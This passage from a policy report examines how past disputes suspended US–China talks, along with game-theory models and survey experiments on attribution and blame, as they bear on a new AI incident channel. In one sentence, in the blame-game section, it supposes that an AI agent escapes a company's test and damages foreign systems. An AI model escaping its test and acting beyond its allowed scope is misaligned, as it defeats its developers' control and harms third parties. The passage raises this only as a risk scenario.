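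In April 2001, American officials again struggled to reach anyone in Beijing. Neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Chinese military would answer or return calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, according to Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. Prueher had commanded American forces in the Pacific at the height of the Taiwan Strait crisis in March 1996, and later told a Chinese officer that he remembered wishing he had the officer's telephone number. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered both in April 2001 and after the Belgrade bombing, according to Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. President George W. Bush ended up making his first appeal in public, from the White House.

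The wording of an American letter settled the immediate crisis. Jiang had demanded an apology and an end to American reconnaissance flights. On 11 April Prueher delivered what diplomats came to call the "letter of two sorries", the subject of ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). In it the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it took no responsibility for the collision. China could present the letter as an apology, and released the crew.

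This time Washington restricted the talks. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's department drafted a memo on 30 April suspending contacts with the Chinese military. The White House objected, so Rumsfeld limited contacts instead and approved them case by case. He had begun reviewing their value before the collision, and might have cut some anyway. The main defence talks resumed in late 2002, after Jiang visited Bush in Texas. By then nobody had settled who caused the collision. CPTV's 2026 anniversary piece, *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff*, notes that the two countries still give very different accounts of it.

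### Hacking accusations, with and without a break

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly traced years of commercial hacking to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Beijing denied the accusation, but the two governments went ahead with a joint working group on cyber security, which first met that July. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus credits the group with easing the tension caused by the Mandiant report.

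On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the same unit with stealing trade information from American companies. It was the first American indictment of state-sponsored hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014). China immediately suspended the working group. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charges "deliberately fabricated" and accused Washington of large-scale hacking of its own.

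The comparison is useful because the unit and the alleged conduct barely changed between the two accusations. The second accusation, unlike the first, came from a government, in a criminal court, against named officers in uniform. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, may also explain the different response, because by 2014 China could leave the talks and still present itself as the victim.

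The two governments kept negotiating after a far larger theft. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had copied federal employees' files, and the known number of people affected later reached about 21.5 million. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect, but the administration never formally accused Beijing. Clapper also said American agencies would have done the same given the chance. China denied involvement and later blamed criminals.

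That September, as Washington prepared sanctions over commercial hacking, a senior Chinese security official came to negotiate. During Xi's state visit two weeks later, the presidents agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies or knowingly support such hacking. They also set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for resolving problems with requests for help. The agreement did not cover the personnel files because stealing them was ordinary espionage. The negotiators could therefore agree on future conduct without first deciding who had taken the files.

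The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and the hotline opened that year. The Trump administration reorganised the talks and held a session in October 2017, but no regular meetings followed. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. Neither side had announced a suspension, but the talks had lapsed by then, much as the Geneva AI channel later did.

In November 2024 US agencies confirmed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied customers' call records. China denied the accusation. Three days after the confirmation, Biden and Xi met in Lima and reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. A serious and contested accusation evidently didn't stop the two leaders from talking about AI. But the cyber dialogue that China might have suspended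 in protest had already lapsed, so the episode can't show whether such a channel would have survived. The AI dialogue survived the distillation accusation in September 2026, which is a more direct test, though the dialogue was only days old.

### Taiwan and the balloon

Disagreements over Taiwan have interrupted talks more often than disputed incidents have. After Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China announced eight measures. It cancelled planned talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. China objected to an American leader treating the island as something other than Chinese territory, and nobody disputed that the visit had taken place.

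In early February 2023, while much of the military contact between the two countries was still suspended, the United States said that China had sent a surveillance balloon across its territory. China called it a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and American aircraft shot the balloon down. China's defence minister then refused a call from his American counterpart.

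Accounts of the military telephone link in those months differ slightly. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, says that China ignored crisis communications during the balloon incident. Karson and Koh say that the line lay dormant but that China never formally suspended it, either then or in 2022. The practical effect for the United States was nearly the same. The link had reportedly worked in 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to attack. China could accept that reassurance without conceding anything.

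Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023 with the balloon's purpose still in dispute. The Pentagon said later that month that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. That statement narrowed the disagreement a little, but only after the main diplomatic channel had reopened. Military talks resumed in stages after Biden and Xi met in California that November.

In the same month, the two governments held their first nuclear arms control talks in five years. China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists approvals of $300 million in December, $75 million in February and two packages worth $660 million in June. China had not formally ended the talks after the earlier approvals, so the sales alone may not explain the timing. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms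 Control Talks With the US*, points to another reason, which is that both sides were disappointed with the talks. The Americans had wanted more openness about China's arsenal and complained that they learned nothing new. The Chinese had hoped to hear that the United States might stop treating China as a strategic competitor. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that China's defence minister also declined to meet the US defence secretary in November 2024, the first such break in a year.

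The pattern has continued under Trump. Taiwan News, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Beijing stopped discussing a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, after Washington approved an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025. Talks about the trip later resumed, but in May 2026 China reportedly withheld approval until Trump decided on another $14 billion package. Reuters could not verify the report, according to StratNews Global's *Taiwan Arms Package Becomes New U.S.-China Flashpoint*.

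In September 2026 the same dispute threatened the summit that produced the AI incident channel. China told Washington that it would cancel Xi's visit if the United States approved new arms sales first, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The $14 billion package was still stalled days after the summit, according to Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026). Military talks have since gone ahead. Officials from both defence ministries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Later that month the two militaries held their annual talks on safety at sea in Shanghai. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) describes those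 talks as candid and practical. If Trump approves the package, these meetings would be obvious candidates for China to suspend, and the AI dialogue might be too.

### Disputed facts or sovereignty

Disagreements about facts contributed to four of the suspensions: Belgrade, Hainan, the 2014 indictment and the balloon. In each, one government also believed that the other had violated its territory or humiliated its officials. In the Taiwan cases, such a belief was enough to stop talks without any factual dispute. The two presidents still reached agreements in 2015 and 2024, when the facts were in dispute but the intrusions were secret and Washington indicted no officials before the leaders met.

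So an affront to sovereignty or status seems to matter more to whether talks are suspended than uncertainty about who was responsible for an incident. For the imagined attack on an American port, a private complaint to Beijing about the Chengdu company would probably threaten the AI talks less than criminal charges against officials of the ministry behind it, even if the evidence were the same.

However, sovereignty can be made to explain almost any suspension, because a government that has decided to leave can describe almost any accusation as an insult. China has also tolerated many arms sales to Taiwan without suspending talks. How much a government stands to gain from the talks at the time probably matters too. China returned to the WTO negotiations within months of the Belgrade bombing because it wanted membership. In 2015 it wanted to avoid sanctions and protect a state visit.

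The effect of the harm's severity is harder to isolate. People died in Belgrade and near Hainan, but nobody is known to have died because of the stolen personnel files or telephone records. An AI-enabled attack that killed Americans could lead to demands to suspend talks, which neither hacking case did. The United States was the injured party in both hacking cases and chose to keep talking, but a future administration in that position might choose differently.

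These cases are few, and they are not independent of one another. Four of the nine rows in the table concern Taiwan, and the balloon arrived during an existing freeze. None of the suspensions began with an AI incident. The list also favours dramatic events such as the embassy bombing, because a meeting that officials quietly fail to schedule leaves little trace. The Colby case is public only because someone told a newspaper. Accusations that diplomats made in private and then dropped are missing too, so nobody can calculate how often an accusation leads to a suspension.

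### What happened to unofficial dialogues

Official freezes have sometimes interrupted meetings between experts and retired officials as well. The Sanya Initiative, a dialogue between retired American and Chinese generals and admirals, began in 2008. When China suspended military exchanges over arms sales in January 2010, organisers postponed the group's next meeting. The group met in Beijing that October, at about the time official maritime talks resumed. An unofficial dialogue that depends on serving officers' approval may be suspended for as long as the official one.

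At other times Beijing has kept unofficial contacts open while refusing official ones. In July 2023 China's defence minister received Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, in Beijing, weeks after declining to meet the US defence secretary at a conference in Singapore. The White House called it unfortunate that a private citizen could have a meeting that the Pentagon could not. Governments can use such contacts to pass messages, but they can also use them to keep some of the benefits of talking while punishing the other side by refusing official talks. They can also use them to apply pressure. Kan reports that the Chinese side of the Sanya group asked its American guests for help with Beijing's objections to the law under which Washington arms Taiwan, and that Owens later published an article opposing that law.

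American and Chinese nuclear experts met in Shanghai in early 2024, between the only round of official arms control talks and China's decision to halt them. The Chinese team, led by a former head of the country's nuclear weapons laboratory, assured the Americans that China would not use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. It also insisted on a session for young scholars, which Kulacki reads as a sign that China wanted the contacts to last. But one long-standing Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" in the process. The Chinese experts' impressions reached senior officials, and Kulacki thinks they very likely contributed to the suspension.

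## What formal models say about uncertain blame

The record of suspended talks is too short to separate the effect of doubt about guilt from the effects of other events at the time. Game theory can isolate it. A theorist specifies the players, what each knows and what each gains or loses from every outcome, then works out what self-interested players would do. The conclusions hold only if the assumptions do, and they don't show how often real governments behave that way. Four published models bear on disputed incidents, although none deals with AI.

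### When it pays to blame

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-player game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. Some attackers are "vulnerable", meaning that blame would hurt them, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage their standing. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

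A victim that doesn't know has to weigh three payoffs. It gains *g* if it blames a vulnerable attacker. It loses *C* if it blames an attacker that it can't hurt, because it then looks powerless or invites revenge. If it stays silent it pays a cost of inaction, *n*, which grows with public outcry. Let *v* be the probability, in the victim's estimate, that the attacker is vulnerable. Blame then brings *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* on average and silence brings −*n*, so blame pays when

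*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If *g* = 1 and *C* = 2 (both invented values) and there is no outcry, the victim blames the attacker only when it is more than two-thirds sure. If outcry raises *n* to 0.8, the threshold falls to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about the attack.

The probability *v* differs from the probability of guilt, because a government can be certain who attacked it and still keep quiet if an accusation would achieve nothing. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria stayed silent after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. They also describe the opposite case, in which Washington publicly blamed Russia in 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. They attribute the accusation to mounting public pressure. The examples illustrate the model more than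 they test it, because after the event one can nearly always find a value of *n* that explains a silence.

In this model, a third party or an accident can also break a peace between two governments. The victim has to believe that the other government was responsible and find blame worthwhile. The accused government, now a victim itself, then has to find it worthwhile to attack in return. An outsider who wanted US–China talks to fail would prefer a conspicuous event, such as a port shutdown, to a quiet theft of files, because a large outcry makes up for thin evidence. An AI agent that escaped from a company's test and damaged foreign systems could start the same sequence without a saboteur. Edwards and colleagues exclude the possibility that a victim knowingly blames an innocent party, which a government that already wanted to leave the talks might do.

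### Hiding behind the usual suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a signal representing everything it can learn about the event, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal may suggest an attack when none took place, miss a real one or suggest the wrong culprit.

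Retaliating against a suspect brings the defender a benefit of *y* if the suspect is guilty and a loss, *y* − 1, if the suspect is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates when its belief that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. Unlike in the blame game, this belief is about guilt itself.

The attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. When one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less. The others then run a smaller risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Defenders also blame the wrong party when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intrusions into military computers that came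 through Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq at first, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker impersonate the others. The attacker impersonates a rival more often if the rival is more aggressive, or if the rival's attacks are easier to detect, identify or imitate. The researchers see China as a tempting state to impersonate because Washington already suspects it. In 2009, investigators uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation that originated in China, but they could not rule out that another state had run it from there. In an earlier essay for general readers, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommended restraint when the origin of an attack is unclear.

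The impersonator in this model only wants to escape punishment, whereas a saboteur of talks wants Washington to blame China. By the model's logic, saboteurs who frame China often enough make the next attempt less convincing. Suppose Washington considers a real Chinese attack four times as likely as an imitation, so it is 80% confident that China is guilty. If it learns that imitators are three times as active as it had thought, the odds drop to four to three and its confidence to 57%. Real Chinese attackers also benefit from this doubt, however, and Baliga and colleagues think the doubt helps explain American reluctance to retaliate against China.

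Better evidence can even lead to more attacks. In one example from the model, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers, which may be a false alarm. It retaliates two-thirds of the time, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, but they find it in only a quarter of real attacks. When they don't find it, they now consider a false alarm more likely, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities. The increase depends on the attacker knowing what the analysts can recognise, and some other improvements, such as fewer false alarms, never increase attacks in the model.

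Baliga and colleagues show that a defender can become less safe by acquiring a weaker weapon. If using it by mistake does little harm, the defender is tempted to use it whenever it is unsure, and attackers have less to fear. They do not discuss talks, but suspending talks resembles such a weapon. A government can do it quickly and reverse it later, and a mistaken suspension is much less embarrassing than a mistaken military strike. That may be one reason why a government that is unsure whom to blame cancels a meeting instead of doing nothing. It might be better off promising in advance not to do so. The comparison is imperfect, because a suspension also harms the government that orders it.

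### Sabotage from within one side

Sometimes everyone agrees which side the attackers come from, but disputes whether that side's leaders tolerated them. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, ask why extremists wreck some peace negotiations and not others. In their model, a government negotiates with moderates on the other side, who are supposed to restrain their extremists. The government doesn't know whether the moderates are sincere. The extremists oppose a settlement, so they attack to make the government more suspicious of the moderates.

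How suspicious the government becomes after an attack depends on how strong it thinks the moderates are. If it thinks they are weak, it expects some attacks however hard they try to prevent them, so an attack gives it little evidence of whether they are sincere. If it thinks they are strong, it concludes that they could have stopped the attack and chose not to. Extremists are therefore most likely to succeed when the government believes the moderates are strong.

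The main case is the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. Bombings by the militant group Hamas in 1993 and 1994 did not stop the talks, when most Israelis doubted that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat could control the group. In January 1996 Arafat won the first Palestinian election by a landslide and looked much stronger. Hamas bombed Israeli cities in the following weeks, and the Labor government that had negotiated with Arafat lost the election in May. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) argues that Israelis now saw Arafat as unwilling rather than unable to stop the violence. The sequence fits the model, but the 1996 bombings also came in quick succession just before an Israeli election, and might have had a similar effect even if Arafat had looked weak.

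The timing of an incident also matters. In November 1979 Iranian radicals seized 52 Americans in Tehran, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser. Kydd and Walter see the seizure as an attempt to prevent a reconciliation. The United States had also admitted the deposed shah for medical treatment two weeks earlier, which angered many Iranians, so the meeting was probably not the only cause.

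This suggests that an outsider who wants US–China talks to fail would act from inside China, or appear to, shortly before an important meeting. The Chinese government has a reputation for closely controlling its internet and its companies. In the imagined port attack, Washington would find Beijing's denial easier to believe if it thought the Chinese state was weak, but few governments want to call themselves weak. Beijing may likewise doubt that an American AI company with military contracts acted without its government's knowledge. Edwards and colleagues give a similar example from 2008. After another group fired rockets, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for any attack from Gaza because Hamas governed the territory.

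Kydd and Walter recommend third-party monitoring because a government often can't see how hard the other side tried to prevent an attack and has to judge mainly by whether one happened. After an AI incident, evidence that Beijing had arrested the operators or closed their accounts could therefore protect the talks, even if those steps came too late to prevent the damage.

A saboteur might be able to damage talks without carrying out an attack. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2012) shows that a hawkish extremist can make conflict between two players more likely just by sending a public message. This works only if hawkish behaviour by one player makes the other more hawkish too, rather than making it back down. The exchange of accusations over the coronavirus in March 2020 looks more like mutual escalation than backing down, so a forged document about an AI attack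 could be enough to damage talks.

### An illustration: does an inquiry save the talks?

None of these models includes an inquiry that both governments might agree to, but a simple example with invented numbers shows what one could do. A government stays in talks as long as it puts the probability that the other side is guilty below two-thirds, which corresponds to *y* = 1/3 in the model of Baliga and colleagues. An inquiry incriminates a guilty party 90% of the time and an innocent one 30% of the time, and otherwise clears them.

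Bayes' rule gives the government's belief after each finding. If its initial belief is *p*, its belief after an incriminating finding is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*)),

and its belief after a clearing finding is

0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)).

If the initial belief is 0.8, the other side is guilty in 80 of 100 imaginary incidents. The inquiry incriminates it in 72 of those and clears it in eight. The inquiry also incriminates it in six of the 20 incidents where it is innocent.

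| Per 100 incidents | Initial belief 0.8 | Initial belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty and incriminated | 72 | 45 |
| Innocent but incriminated | 6 | 15 |
| Guilty but cleared | 8 | 5 |
| Innocent and cleared | 14 | 35 |
| Belief after an incriminating finding | 72/78 = 92% | 45/60 = 75% |
| Belief after a clearing finding | 8/22 = 36% | 5/40 = 12.5% |
| Talks without an inquiry | End | Survive |
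| Talks with an inquiry | Survive in 22 | End in 60 |

If the government starts with a 0.8 probability that the other side is to blame, it is already above the threshold for leaving the talks. It leaves unless the inquiry changes its mind, which happens in 22 of 100 incidents. If it starts at 0.5, it would have stayed without an inquiry, but the inquiry leads it to leave in 60 of 100 incidents. The other side is innocent in 15 of those 60.

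An honest inquiry doesn't reduce suspicion on average. A government that starts at 80% suspicion ends up at 92% in 78 of 100 incidents and at 36% in the other 22, which still averages 80%. Because the finding can move suspicion either way, an inquiry can help the talks if the government was about to leave and endanger them if it was going to stay. With these error rates, an inquiry can end the talks only if initial suspicion is between 40% and two-thirds, and can save them only if it is between two-thirds and about 93%. Below 40% or above about 93%, neither finding changes the decision.

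An inquiry protects talks mainly when suspicion is already high. A government might also want one for other reasons, such as punishing the right culprit. In eight of the 22 incidents where the inquiry saves the talks, the government keeps negotiating with a party that did attack it.

An inquiry can also help by delaying the decision. If the government agrees to wait for the findings, the talks continue while the investigators work, even if the findings later incriminate the other side. But in this illustration, a government that is 80% sure has no reason to wait. It would have to value the talks enough to wait, or have made a promise before the incident that it would be worse off breaking.

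### When the assumptions fail

The fixed threshold is the least realistic part of the illustration. In the blame game, the threshold falls as public outcry makes it harder to stay silent, and the threshold for leaving talks probably moves in a similar way. Surveys can measure some of this pressure. Suppose outcry lowers the threshold for leaving from two-thirds to 40%. A government that is 50% sure would now leave at once, and the inquiry that endangered the talks in calmer conditions would save them in 40 of 100 incidents. If the outcry fades during a few months of waiting and the threshold returns to two-thirds, the same government would stay without any finding, so delay could do more good than the inquiry itself.

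Publishing the findings may lower the threshold again. Edwards and colleagues assume that inaction hurts a victim at least as much when it knows who attacked it as when it doesn't, because the public asks why a powerful country does nothing about a known attacker. A published report that incriminates China would therefore make Washington more confident of Chinese guilt and also make it harder for Washington to keep talking at any given level of confidence. A confidential report would affect the threshold less, but journalists might obtain it.

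The illustration also assumes an honest inquiry whose error rates the government knows and accepts. An accused government can withhold records or refuse access, either because it is guilty or simply to avoid blame. Suppose that obstruction reduces the inquiry's chance of incriminating a guilty party from 90% to 50%. A clearing finding then lowers the belief in guilt only from 80% to 74%, still above the two-thirds threshold, so the talks end whatever the investigators conclude. With the same 30% rate of false incrimination, the inquiry must incriminate more than 65% of guilty parties before a clearing finding can save the talks. An innocent government that restricts an inquiry therefore weakens its own defence. The joint report on COVID-19 had this weakness, and its dismissal of a laboratory leak did little to reassure Washington.

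Many inquiries also neither clear nor incriminate anyone, as with the WHO advisory group's 2025 report. Such a finding leaves the government about as uncertain as it was before the inquiry, and the wait has only delayed its decision.

Finally, different parts of a government can hold different beliefs and act separately. American intelligence agencies never agreed on the origin of COVID-19, so the government had no single estimate to compare with a threshold. The fate of the talks can then depend on which office acts first. The US–China cyber working group first met in 2013, months after a private company accused a Chinese army unit of hacking, but never met again after American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers in 2014.

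In that case China, the accused, suspended the working group. In the illustration only the accuser can leave, so it probably understates the danger of an inquiry when suspicion is low. An accuser that is 20% sure of the other side's guilt would stay in the talks even after an incriminating finding, which would raise its belief to only 43%. But an innocent government may well walk out after a joint inquiry publicly incriminates it.

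## Experiments on reactions to uncertain blame

In the formal models, a government compares its confidence in the other side's guilt with some threshold before it acts. Survey experiments can test whether people reason in a similar way. Researchers describe an attack to respondents, randomly vary a detail, such as how sure the government is about the culprit, and compare the answers. Because the variation is random, a large difference in the answers probably comes from the detail rather than from differences between the respondents. But the respondents are only reading about an imaginary attack and have nothing at stake. None of the experiments below involves an AI incident, and nearly all of them concern retaliation or the use of force rather than talks.

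### Certainty, damage and the suspect

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, when the victim identified a culprit and how certain the identification was. The timing and certainty of the identification, which they group together as the attack's "covertness", had the largest effect on support for retaliation. Support was high regardless of the attack's scale.

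Bloch and McManus (2024) point out in *Denying the Obvious* that Hedgecock and Sukin's respondents saw only a terse official statement, with no supporting evidence and no reply from the accused. In a larger political dispute, people would hear more than their own government's verdict. If Washington blamed China for an attack on an American port, for example, Beijing would probably reply within hours.

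The identity of the suspect also changes how much doubt matters. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to cyberattacks. Support for retaliation fell when attribution was less certain, but respondents gave diplomatic allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, and their political party also made a difference. In the terms of the formal models, Americans seem to apply a lower threshold to a country they already distrust, so weak evidence against China could do more harm than the same evidence against an ally. Shandler nonetheless said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that voters would not write a "blank check" for retaliation after every attack.

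Researchers disagree about how damage affects support for retaliation. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Leal and Musgrave ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an attack at once to estimate the effect of each. Americans generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but favoured harsher retaliation as deaths and economic losses rose. They were also harsher towards state agencies and terrorist groups than towards individuals or civilian hackers. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder theory* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars in damage justified about the same retaliation as several deaths.

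That seems to contradict Hedgecock and Sukin, who found no effect of scale. Both results could hold if people want some retaliation after almost any attack but more after a costly one. An AI-driven port shutdown that killed nobody could then still produce strong demands for a response if the economic losses were very large.

### What a denial achieves

Bloch and McManus tested whether a denial helps the accused even when the evidence contradicts it. Their American respondents read that warships had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Some read that the accused government claimed responsibility, and others read that it denied involvement. The researchers combined respondents' support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war into a scale from 0 to 100.

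| Accused | Evidence in the story | Respondents | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers | 954 | About 14 points lower |
| Qatar | Independent observers | 477 | About 20 points lower |
| Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | 492 | About 3 points lower, possibly by chance |

With the weaker evidence, Iran's denial cut average support for an airstrike by 22% and for war by 19%, partly by leaving some respondents unsure who had attacked. Bloch and McManus estimate that this doubt accounted for 32% of the effect in the first Iranian case and 60% in the Qatari one. A denial also made respondents feel less insulted and worry less that doing nothing would harm their country's reputation. The estimated shares are less certain than the overall effect because the researchers could randomise the denial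 but not people's reactions to it.

Stronger evidence removed most of the benefit of denying. A denial still made respondents less certain of Iran's guilt, but it no longer clearly reduced their sense of insult. Apart from the effect of that doubt, the denial may even have made them slightly keener to escalate, although that result could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, which Bloch and McManus discuss, found that American support for an airstrike or war did not differ significantly whether Russia denied or claimed responsibility for an explosion at a NATO base.

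These studies compare a denial with a confession, but a government accused of sabotage rarely confesses. In the port case, Beijing would more realistically choose between a flat denial, silence and a promise to investigate. Bloch and McManus expected silence and partial denials to calm people less than a total denial, but left testing this to later research. Their results therefore don't show whether offering to share server records through the incident channel would work better for Beijing than a denial.

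### Frequent but milder retaliation

A state can also distance itself from an attack by using a proxy. The victim may be sure that the state sponsors the group but unable to show that the state ordered the attack. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. It was either an armed attack or a cyberattack, and the attackers were Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose one of eight responses, ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

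Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it used force after a cyberattack or hit the sponsor after a proxy's attack. By that definition, 41% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5% after an armed attack. The list of responses exaggerates this gap, because cadets who read about an armed attack by Iran's army had no harsher option.

The researchers therefore compared the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected by chance. Picking at random from the list would therefore have produced a gap of 14 percentage points between the two attacks, but the actual gap was 45.

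Escalation was more common after deniable attacks, but fewer cadets wanted the harshest response, an armed attack on Iran. When Iran's army attacked, 27% of cadets wanted this response. When insurgents sponsored by Iran attacked, 7% did, even though 71% of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. One cadet explained that without proof of Iran's role, the United States would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran.

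The cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor also had to guess whether a state was behind them. Of these 245 cadets, 104 thought there was no sponsor, 44 suspected Iran, and 29 suspected China, which the scenario had not mentioned. Though those 29 are a small minority, they show that some people will readily suspect a familiar rival when the evidence points to nobody.

Americans also leaned towards milder measures after a real hack. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russian hackers entered US government networks through a software company's updates. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% of respondents wanted offensive retaliation, whether digital or physical, and another 42% preferred sanctions. More than two-thirds wanted offensive retaliation when they read about an imaginary physical theft of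 personal data by Russian-sponsored attackers. However, people may react differently to a real event that has already happened without visible harm to them.

If doubt makes people want a response but not a dangerous one, it could make a military reprisal less likely and a suspension of talks more likely. However, the cadets could not choose to suspend talks, and a majority in every group preferred an armed attack or a cyberattack to sanctions or words. It is still unknown whether people would choose suspension instead of those measures or in addition to them.

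### Whose accusation people believe

Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that agreement between Republicans and Democrats about who was responsible consistently increased support for retaliation. If both parties accepted Washington's accusation against China, it would be easier for a president to punish China and harder to continue the talks.

It is less clear which kind of accuser persuades people. Bloch and McManus's strongest version combined sailors, satellite pictures, foreign governments and journalists, so it can't show which of them reduced the value of Iran's denial. Bloch and McManus partly blame falling trust in government and the media for people's willingness to believe denials, but in their data, denials did not work consistently better on respondents who distrusted those institutions. These experiments give little basis for predicting whether a company's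 report of an AI incident would be more persuasive than an intelligence agency's.

The same evidence may also persuade a victim more than a bystander. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that people in the attacked country are angrier, and that anger makes them want someone to blame and feel surer that they have found the culprit. They tested this in December 2019 with 402 respondents who read about a terrorist attack, some as citizens of the target country and others as outsiders. The results supported the argument, but only about half of the respondents read about an attack that nobody had claimed. Pischedda and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in confident attribution, so they could have missed a smaller one.

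Other psychologists have found something similar in mock trials, where jurors who saw gruesome photographs were more likely to convict. A neutral expert and an American official might therefore read the same port logs and honestly disagree about how much they prove. The experiment did not include citizens of an accused country, whose anger might make them just as confident that their own side is innocent.

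### Backing down in China and Japan

After a public accusation, either government may need to justify restraint to its own citizens. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China on how Chinese leaders might do so in a territorial crisis with Japan. The experiment tested different explanations for not using force, and four reduced public pressure: threatening economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation, and stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats, however, could make the Chinese public more hostile.

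A Japanese experiment from December 2021 had partly similar results. *To war or not to war* describes a scenario in which China has seized territory and Japan's government does not fight back. Taking China to an international court and asking the UN to intervene limited public disapproval the most. Warning of war or casualties also helped, but stressing the economic cost did not. People may accept the economic argument when a war is still avoidable and reject it once their country has lost territory, though the two countries could also just differ.

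UN involvement helped in both experiments, which is mildly encouraging for joint fact-finding. A leader who has referred a dispute to an outside body has something to tell the public while talks continue. But respondents judged a decision not to fight, which is a different kind of restraint from keeping an AI dialogue open after an attack. They also did not have to accept an outside body's finding that their own government was guilty.

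*Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey that asked foreign policy experts in the United States, Britain, Australia and six Indo-Pacific countries about a hypothetical crisis with China. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. Publicity about Chinese public opinion made American, British and Australian experts more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But it more often led the experts to favour standing firm, or even a military response, than to favour compromise. If Beijing answered an AI accusation by encouraging public outrage, Washington might well take the threat seriously and still become less willing to give way.

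Asking each side to imagine the other's position does not reliably help. In parallel experiments in China and the United States, described in a summary from the University of Hong Kong, it backfired when people felt that their identity or goals were threatened.

### Crisis games

Survey respondents usually answer alone, whereas officials argue with colleagues and have to anticipate the other side's next move. Crisis games, also called wargames or tabletop exercises, reproduce some of these conditions. Players take official roles, receive news of an unfolding incident and decide what to do over several rounds.

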